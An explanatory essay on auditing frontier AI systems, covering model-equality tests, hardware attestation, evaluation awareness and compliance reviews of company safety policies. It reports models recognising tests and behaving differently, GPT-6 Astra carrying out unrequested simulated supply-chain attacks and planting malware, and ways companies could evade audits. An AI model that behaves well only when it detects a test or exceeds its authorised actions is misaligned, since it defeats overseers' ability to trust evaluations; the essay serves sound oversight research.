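| The computing effort | A version that reasons for longer may be more capable |
| The date | The company may update the product the day after the test |

METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI blogger Zvi quotes the statement that this version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Testing a stronger model is a cautious way to check a capability threshold, but a poor way to measure how often the released model lies or breaks rules, because further training could have changed those rates in either direction.

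Some companies sell one model in several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, available directly only to vetted customers. Auditors who report that "the model" refuses a request therefore need to say which version they tested. According to 4o4-ai's *GPT-5.5 system card*, a third-party summary, OpenAI ran most of its safety tests for GPT-5.5 on the standard version and generally treated the results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power.

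In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights, and announced a high score for it on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. The software developer Simon Willison missed this at first and reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, then corrected himself. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, several older models scored higher.

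Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta hadn't said that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and said that LMArena had changed its leaderboard policies. Even a specialist reader drew the wrong conclusion, although the votes were real and Meta had disclosed the difference.

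The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that in 29.2 percent of runs the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. The trade news site Forkast adds that Astra created fake identities and pushed malware into code repositories, all in simulation.

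Like tests of helpful-only versions, this test shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. A company's own staff may also use the model with fewer filters. But the 29.2 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the public product would do this. An auditor checking a promise about the product should also run the test with the filters on and report both results.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a very different figure for a related behaviour. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards". The announcement doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If it ran with them, they could account for part of the improvement. The two tests used different scenarios, so neither result refutes the other. Six days after publishing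 the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A correct result can also go out of date within days. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. An audit of flattery finished just before the update would not have described or explained the behavior users saw that week.

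### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An outsider can check which model a service is running by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for checking companies that sell access to models with public weights. These companies have an incentive to serve a quantized model, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits, because it is cheaper to run.

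Theirs is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of observations come from the same source:

1. The auditor chooses prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation.
2. She collects ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the service, using the same settings.
3. She pairs up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same word or word fragment.
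4. She averages the counts for pairs of reference answers, for pairs of service answers and for mixed pairs. The test statistic is the sum of the two same-source averages minus twice the mixed average.
5. She shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the statistic, for example 1,000 times. If the original statistic is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the service differs from the reference copy.

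Suppose pairs of reference answers match at 12 positions on average, pairs of service answers at 14 and mixed pairs at 9. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If all the answers came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal, so the statistic would be close to zero.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. Median power was 77.4 percent against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern). Many services return only plain text, so a harder version of the test compares characters rather than words. It still detected every swap between different models except those within the Llama family, where power was about 75 percent. The word-level test also detected retraining more than half the time, even when the new training data was computer code and the test prompts came from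 Wikipedia. This is useful for safety audits because an update that weakens a model's safety training may also change its answers about unrelated subjects.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They used a stricter 1 percent threshold, and no single audit cost more than a dollar. Eleven services differed from the weights that Meta had published, including all four from Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. One Perplexity service was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every service from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI and discloses this in the paper.)

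A failed test doesn't show why a service differs. The provider may have quantized the model, added a hidden instruction or made a programming mistake, and the difference may not affect safety at all. Passing doesn't show that every safeguard is still running. A filter that only blocks questions about weapons doesn't change Wikipedia continuations, so an auditor checking for that filter has to include prompts that trigger it.

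*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later applied the method to quantized versions of smaller models and found much lower power. The test detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent, which is its false alarm rate. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model from a reputable provider, because companies use different software to run models. The test can therefore miss real changes and flag honest providers.

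*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the service's answer to each prompt with a set of answers from the reference copy and records where it ranks among them. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The paper also aims for a test that is hard for a provider to evade, partly by using few queries.

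A provider can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. At a rate of 10 percent, only 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case while allowing for providers' legitimate choices, such as how randomly the model picks its words. These choices change how surprising all the answers are for the claimed model, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain unusual whatever the setting. The paper reports that rival tests had no power to detect this 10 percent substitution once they had to tolerate the same choices.

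All of these tests need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, because answers alone don't show whether the right model produced them. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can download a copy. For a closed frontier model, only the company she is auditing has copies. She can instead record answers during the audit and compare the public product with them later, which would detect many changes. But if she recorded them through a special connection set up by the company, a match shows only that the public product resembles the model the company provided through that connection. She should therefore also record answers through an ordinary customer account on the days she runs her tests.

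### When the company tries to deceive the auditor

Volkswagen showed how a company can pass an official test with a product that behaves differently in use. About 11 million of its diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. During the test, the software fully switched on the pollution controls. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions with portable equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators in September 2015, after they had pressed it to explain for more than a year.

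More laboratory tests would only have produced more good results. The researchers succeeded because the software couldn't distinguish their drive from anyone else's. An AI company could recognise an auditor by her account, her network address or prompts from a well-known test set, and then send her requests to a more cautious model. To reduce this risk, she can buy accounts without identifying herself, write prompts that look like ordinary use and compare the answers with those saved by real customers.

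Computer scientists have studied how much a company's answers to an auditor limit what it can do elsewhere. In 2022 Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang proposed a standard for fairness audits that they called manipulation-proof. The standard assumes that after answering the auditor's queries, the company may switch to any other model that would have given the same answers. An audit meets the standard only if its fairness estimate stays accurate whichever model the company picks.

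How efficiently an auditor can meet this standard depends on how flexible the company's model is. Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone above a single income limit. If it rejects an applicant earning $30,000 and approves one earning $31,000, she knows its decision for almost everyone else. A large neural network could give the same two answers and treat all other applicants in any way. In 2024 Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing queries does better than random sampling for measures such as the gap between two groups' approval rates.

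Random sampling works only if the company must treat the sampled cases like all others. An auditor can ensure this by sampling decisions the company has already made about real users, provided the company can't alter the records. Otherwise, the company must commit to one model before it sees the auditor's questions, in a way the auditor can check later.

### Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

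Such a commitment can be a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another set of weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The company can publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights. It then has to show that the model answering the public has the same fingerprint as the model the auditor tested, which it can do in two main ways.

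**Hardware attestation.** Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. When the company loads a model there, the processor calculates the fingerprint of the software and weights, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one in the audit report. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses this method as an alternative to tests based on outputs.

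In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. A frontier model runs on many linked chips, so the protection has to cover the links as well.

The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is a minor concern for a company protecting itself against outsiders. But an audited company may own the machines, and would then have that access. Tamper-evident seals, cameras and unannounced inspections would make such an attack riskier, but they would also make the audit more expensive.

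**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. A company uses one to prove that the model with a given fingerprint turned a given input into a given output, without revealing anything else about the weights. Its software translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations and commits to the values in them. The verifier then checks random combinations of the equations. If the company changed even one step, the check would almost certainly fail.

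These proofs take far longer than the calculation they verify. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in under 15 minutes. The run itself takes around a second or less. Companies rarely publish the size of frontier models, but for a model with a trillion parameters, the same method would need up to about 19 hours per run if time grew in proportion to size. Faster methods and more hardware would reduce that time, but proving every answer to millions of users is still far from practical.

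An auditor doesn't need a proof of every answer. The company could log each answer with the fingerprint of the model that produced it, and she could later demand proofs for a random sample. If the company had used a different model for 10 percent of answers, 30 proofs would expose at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. She would need answers that customers had received, because the company could otherwise leave the other model's answers out of the log.

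Even a perfect proof would leave several things open:

- It covers only what the company put into the fingerprint. If that includes the weights but not the system prompt, tools and filters, any of these could have changed.
- It says nothing about other models that the company runs internally or on machines outside the scheme.
- It doesn't show that the model is safe. A harmful answer can have a valid proof.
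- It can't show that a model behaves the same way in a test and in real use.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but a language model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. The model may then behave differently when tested, even though its weights are the same. The term "evaluation awareness" refers only to the ability to recognise a test, not to any change in behaviour that results.

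Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. They can count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. This count is a minimum, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. They can also show the model a record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look for activity associated with tests.

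*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked them directly whether each record was a test. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each closed model family, the newest model scored highest.

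The measurement depends on details that have little to do with awareness. The models rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those by GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of real-use records can change which model ranks highest. A question that works well on one model may work badly on another, and this lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would detect unprompted, on the untested assumption that the models answer honestly.

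Some recent rates come from company documents, others from outside testers. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared tests with real use. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from hugobowne's summary of the model's system card, in *Evaluation Awareness*.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Rate |
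|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written remarks about being tested, early and late in training | 20% → 80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Signs of awareness in internal activity during tests | About 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Samples showing awareness, according to Apollo Research | 41.1% |
| Six OpenAI models, in a test | Written remarks about being tested | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same six models, in real use | Written remarks about being tested | 4.6–23.5% |

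The rates aren't comparable because the testers used different scenarios and definitions, but the trend is probably upward. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reports significantly more written remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. But for Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's measures moved in opposite directions, according to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

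If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the tests it recognises are little evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests without a failure, but the model recognised 80 percent of them. Only the other 600 are informative, which raises the highest failure rate compatible with the results from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent. The tests a model recognises are often the most extreme ones, so the remaining 600 may be the easiest cases and even 0.5 percent may be too low.

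Anthropic decided not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model often wrote that it was in a test. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations of that kind. Withholding the full results is more honest than publishing a reassuring score, but it leaves readers without any result.

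Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether coding agents respect warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

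The matching between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help compare models even when its failure rate is wrong, but an auditor checking a promised limit needs an accurate one.

Other studies suggest that many models don't act on noticing that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews this work, nearly all of which used English. In one 2025 study, only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests under different conditions. Anthropic found that awareness had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the company underestimated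 the model's awareness, and that monitoring written reasoning misses thoughts the model never writes down. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi finds much higher awareness in Google's model than before, and evidence in both directions about whether it matters.

Auditors can make a test more realistic by removing signs that it is a test, such as invented data or obstacles that look planted. OpenAI warns that each generation of models gets better at spotting these signs, so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Auditors would have to measure how easily each new model recognises their tests, as Li and colleagues recommend.

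**Tests built from real traffic.** OpenAI tests new models by replaying past conversations with identifying details removed. If an agent departs from the recorded session, another language model simulates its tools' responses, based on that session and a snapshot of the files. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many serious warning signs.

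These tests begin with requests that people really made, which makes them harder for the model to recognise as tests. But the model can notice inconsistencies in the invented tool responses. OpenAI's employees also aren't typical users. An automated monitor flagged the responses, so the rates depend on what it missed.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the activity linked to recognising tests and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then wrote fewer remarks about being tested. In Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The result for Mythos Preview was similar, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed,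 Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests. Or it may use the same suspicion to recognise when someone is trying to misuse it, so suppressing the suspicion disables a defence that would also work in real use. The explanations have opposite implications for an audit, and the experiment can't show which is right. Suppression may also remove the remarks without removing all the awareness. An auditor should still ask for this experiment, because a large increase in misbehaviour would be a clear reason not to rely on the ordinary tests.

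### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire when conditions change. The auditor would then have to list the events that invalidate each finding. A new system prompt can invalidate a finding about how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not one about what the model can do without safeguards. Giving the model a new tool could invalidate both. A finding about who has to approve a release may hold through several model updates but become invalid when the company reorganises its safety team.

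Brundage and colleagues want to combine different kinds of checks for this reason. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, do extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated tests to watch for changes in the product's behaviour and settings.

Automated monitoring needs a threshold that accounts for repeated testing. If an auditor ran a two-sample test every day at the 1 percent level, she would get three or four false alarms a year from a service that never changed. She could use a much stricter level, which would make small changes harder to detect, or collect more answers after each alarm before declaring a finding expired. The company would also have to tell her about planned changes, because a test of outputs can't detect a new tool that the model rarely uses.

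Yearly audits, like those Illinois will require, are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and had released Mythos 5.2 by the end of November. Most auditors could not have finished a report on the September models before it was partly out of date.

An audit report can at least state the date it applies to. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it was up to 21 July 2026. They published a summary on 22 October. By then OpenAI had expanded the system and said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Their findings are good evidence about the system in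 July, but they don't establish whether the system OpenAI uses now has the same weaknesses.

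## Checking a company's conduct against its written safety policy

Some commitments concern what a company's staff do, not how a model behaves. A compliance review checks these commitments by comparing the company's records with its written policy. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how such a review could work for a frontier developer. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the policy would keep risks acceptable if everyone followed it.

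### From a policy to a list of exceptions

The reviewer first goes through the policy sentence by sentence and lists each obligation. She then decides what evidence would show that the company met it, ideally before she has seen any, so that she doesn't settle for whatever the company hands over. The table shows both steps for six passages of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

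| Obligation | Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates | Yes |
| Cover all publicly deployed models as of a date at most 30 days before publication | The two dates and a list of deployed models | Mostly |
| Share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Access records | No |
| Update the board quarterly on reports that staff have broken the policy | Board minutes and the reports themselves | No |
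| "Promptly investigate" those reports | Dated case files | No, and the reviewer has to decide what "promptly" means |
| "Strive to avoid" weakening safety goals simply because the company can't meet them | Internal messages about why a goal changed | No, and a company that strove and failed has complied |

Checking the second row takes simple arithmetic. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the coverage date of the August report as 15 July, so Anthropic met the 30-day limit if it published by 14 August. The last row is almost impossible to grade. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers report when they can't determine compliance and flag commitments that need a clearer definition. Doing so is more honest than recording a pass.

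The reviewer then inspects the evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four tiers. For example, a company may have promised that staff will escalate serious security alerts. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows that somebody is responsible. Procedural evidence, such as a written protocol, shows that an escalation route exists. Operational evidence, such as an interview with the engineer on call, shows whether staff know about it. Technical evidence, such as the alert log, shows what happened to each alert. A reviewer who sees only the first two tiers can confirm little more than that the company intended to keep its promise.

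When there are too many events to examine, an auditor takes a sample. Suppose a company made 60 internal model deployments in a year, all of which required sign-off, and the auditor checks 25 at random. If six lacked sign-off, she would find at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. If only one lacked sign-off, she would find it about 42 percent of the time, and it could involve the most dangerous model of the year. She should therefore check every high-stakes decision and sample only the routine ones.

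Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to grade a company's compliance. The reviewer can grade it against the policy's own sentences, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. She can rate the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. Or she can test controls, which are specific measures that put a commitment into practice. Their sample rubric breaks the objective "ensure the safety case remains accurate after deployment" into five controls, each marked yes or no, including a quarterly review of threats and a check-in meeting after each release. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.) Controls are much easier to test than vague commitments, but in this scheme the company or a contractor usually designs them, so the reviewer should first check that they cover the whole commitment.

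A company could also get a yes on all five questions in that rubric while its safety case is wrong. The quarterly review may have taken place but missed the main threat. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's staff responded to a security alert but let the test continue. A reviewer who asked only whether somebody had responded would have recorded a pass. To find out whether a procedure works, a reviewer has to judge the decisions made under it or test it with a staged incident.

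Finally she reports the exceptions, meaning the cases where conduct departed from the policy. Anthropic (2026) still displays such a list from October 2024, when the company reviewed its first year under the policy:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
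- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the evaluations weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all of these exceptions posed minimal risk. The late evaluations are the easiest lapse to prove and probably the least important, while weak testing techniques could make a dangerous model look safe. Counting exceptions would treat them alike, so auditors have to explain in their report how much each one matters. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, so the same delay would no longer count as an exception.

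### Scores based on public documents

Outsiders have tried similar checks using only what companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53 percent.

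Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6 percent, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies earned about half the available points, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

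Some points also meant little. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2 percent, but half of the companies couldn't fail because they didn't make models that produce either.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent fits its other figures. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none earned all three points, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8 percent. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was poor, because the company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

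*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' written commitments, rather than their conduct, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. A framework that combined the companies' best clauses on each criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to a lack of known methods. Companies lost points for phrases such as "may consider".

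The frameworks scored especially poorly on checks by people outside the chain of command. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, meaning they gave them no role in checking the framework. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

The two studies give the same companies very different scores:

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
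|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The scores don't conflict, because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for any adequate public sign of action, while Stelling and colleagues compared written plans with what other industries have learned to write down after decades of accidents. But a company can truthfully quote either score. Rankings also depend on the rubric. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues' paper also discloses that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42,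 which came third in their ranking.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. It checks whether each signatory has published the safety framework it promised and what that framework contains. Failing to publish is one of the few breaches that an outsider can prove from public evidence alone. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

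Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline. According to Stelling and colleagues, the final version, published in August, omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. A tracker that recorded only whether a framework existed would have counted the August version as an improvement.

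Stelling and colleagues concede that a company may do more than it writes down or less than it promises, and that outsiders can't tell which without an independent audit. A company also gets credit under their criteria for having a capability threshold, even if the threshold is far too high. It could double its score in a week by rewriting its policy, without changing what its staff do.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

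OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore violating California's SB 53. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the release as the first the company was "treating as High capability" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards against model misbehavior for this release and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

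OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model hadn't shown such autonomy. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card published with the model.

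An auditor who accepts the Midas Project's reading would only have to find out whether the safeguards were running on the release date. One who accepts OpenAI's reading would also have to determine whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no definitive test for that, so it relied on indirect ones. Two auditors with identical files could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and giving them more access wouldn't help.

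It is unclear whether GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the first threshold. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this and was treating the model as High as a precaution. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A company that treats a model as High out of caution might argue that its policy required no safeguards and that any it applied were voluntary.

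The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. If a company can interpret a rule on the day it applies it, it can always choose an interpretation that it has complied with. An auditor could reasonably accept only interpretations that the company published before the decision. OpenAI could have met that test by amending the framework before the launch.

No regulator has publicly ruled on the accusation. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November centres on OpenAI's escaped agents.

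A similar dispute followed in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework requires specific safeguards before development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability can continue. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" one of the models involved had met the definition of "Critical", and the Midas Project's founder agreed, based on "a plain reading".

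### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A company can also withdraw a clear commitment, so that a reviewer can no longer check its conduct against it. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) replaced that structure in version 3.0, released on 24 February. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures on its own. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments".

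Anthropic argues that one company's pause may not reduce the danger. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument may well be right, but it doesn't help someone who relied on the earlier promise. The commitment Anthropic withdrew was also the one that would have required it to give up the most.

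The policy still contains a narrower commitment to delay, in an appendix. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. An auditor checking this commitment would need to know what rival companies are developing. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

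Small edits to a policy can also change what an auditor checks. On 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. An auditor who used the version in force on release day would not have tested for a threat that the policy had covered two weeks earlier.

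Not every change weakens the policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes a change log, which reviewers need because six versions of the policy were in force at different times between January and July 2026. A reviewer has to judge each action by the version that applied that day. The reviewer should also list weakened commitments, separately from broken ones, because a company could otherwise get a clean report by removing commitments before acting against them.

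### Reviews with inside information

Anthropic's current policy commits it to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic and G42 had both made such commitments by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. No results of Anthropic's reviews appear to be public.

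The value of such a review depends on its design. Homewood and colleagues sketch three designs, and the table shows the weakest and the strongest.

| Choice | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, with experts in the subject |
| Evidence | Structural only | All four tiers |
| Yardstick | The policy as written | A full set of controls |
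| Public disclosure | That a review took place | A summary report |
| If the company hasn't complied | No delay to any plans | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues recommend that accounting firms and specialist evaluators such as METR work together on reviews, because accountants know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while the evaluators know frontier AI but know little about checking compliance. Interviews are useful because staff sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told their managers. But staff may keep quiet for fear of retaliation or because their pay depends on a launch, so the reviewer should speak to them privately.

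METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its models' risks and published its criticism. This work is closer to adequacy review, because METR judged whether the evidence supported the conclusions and didn't check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

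In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company's tests of the model's behaviour could detect. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so METR suspected that they had missed more. METR said it was more confident that the risk was very low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

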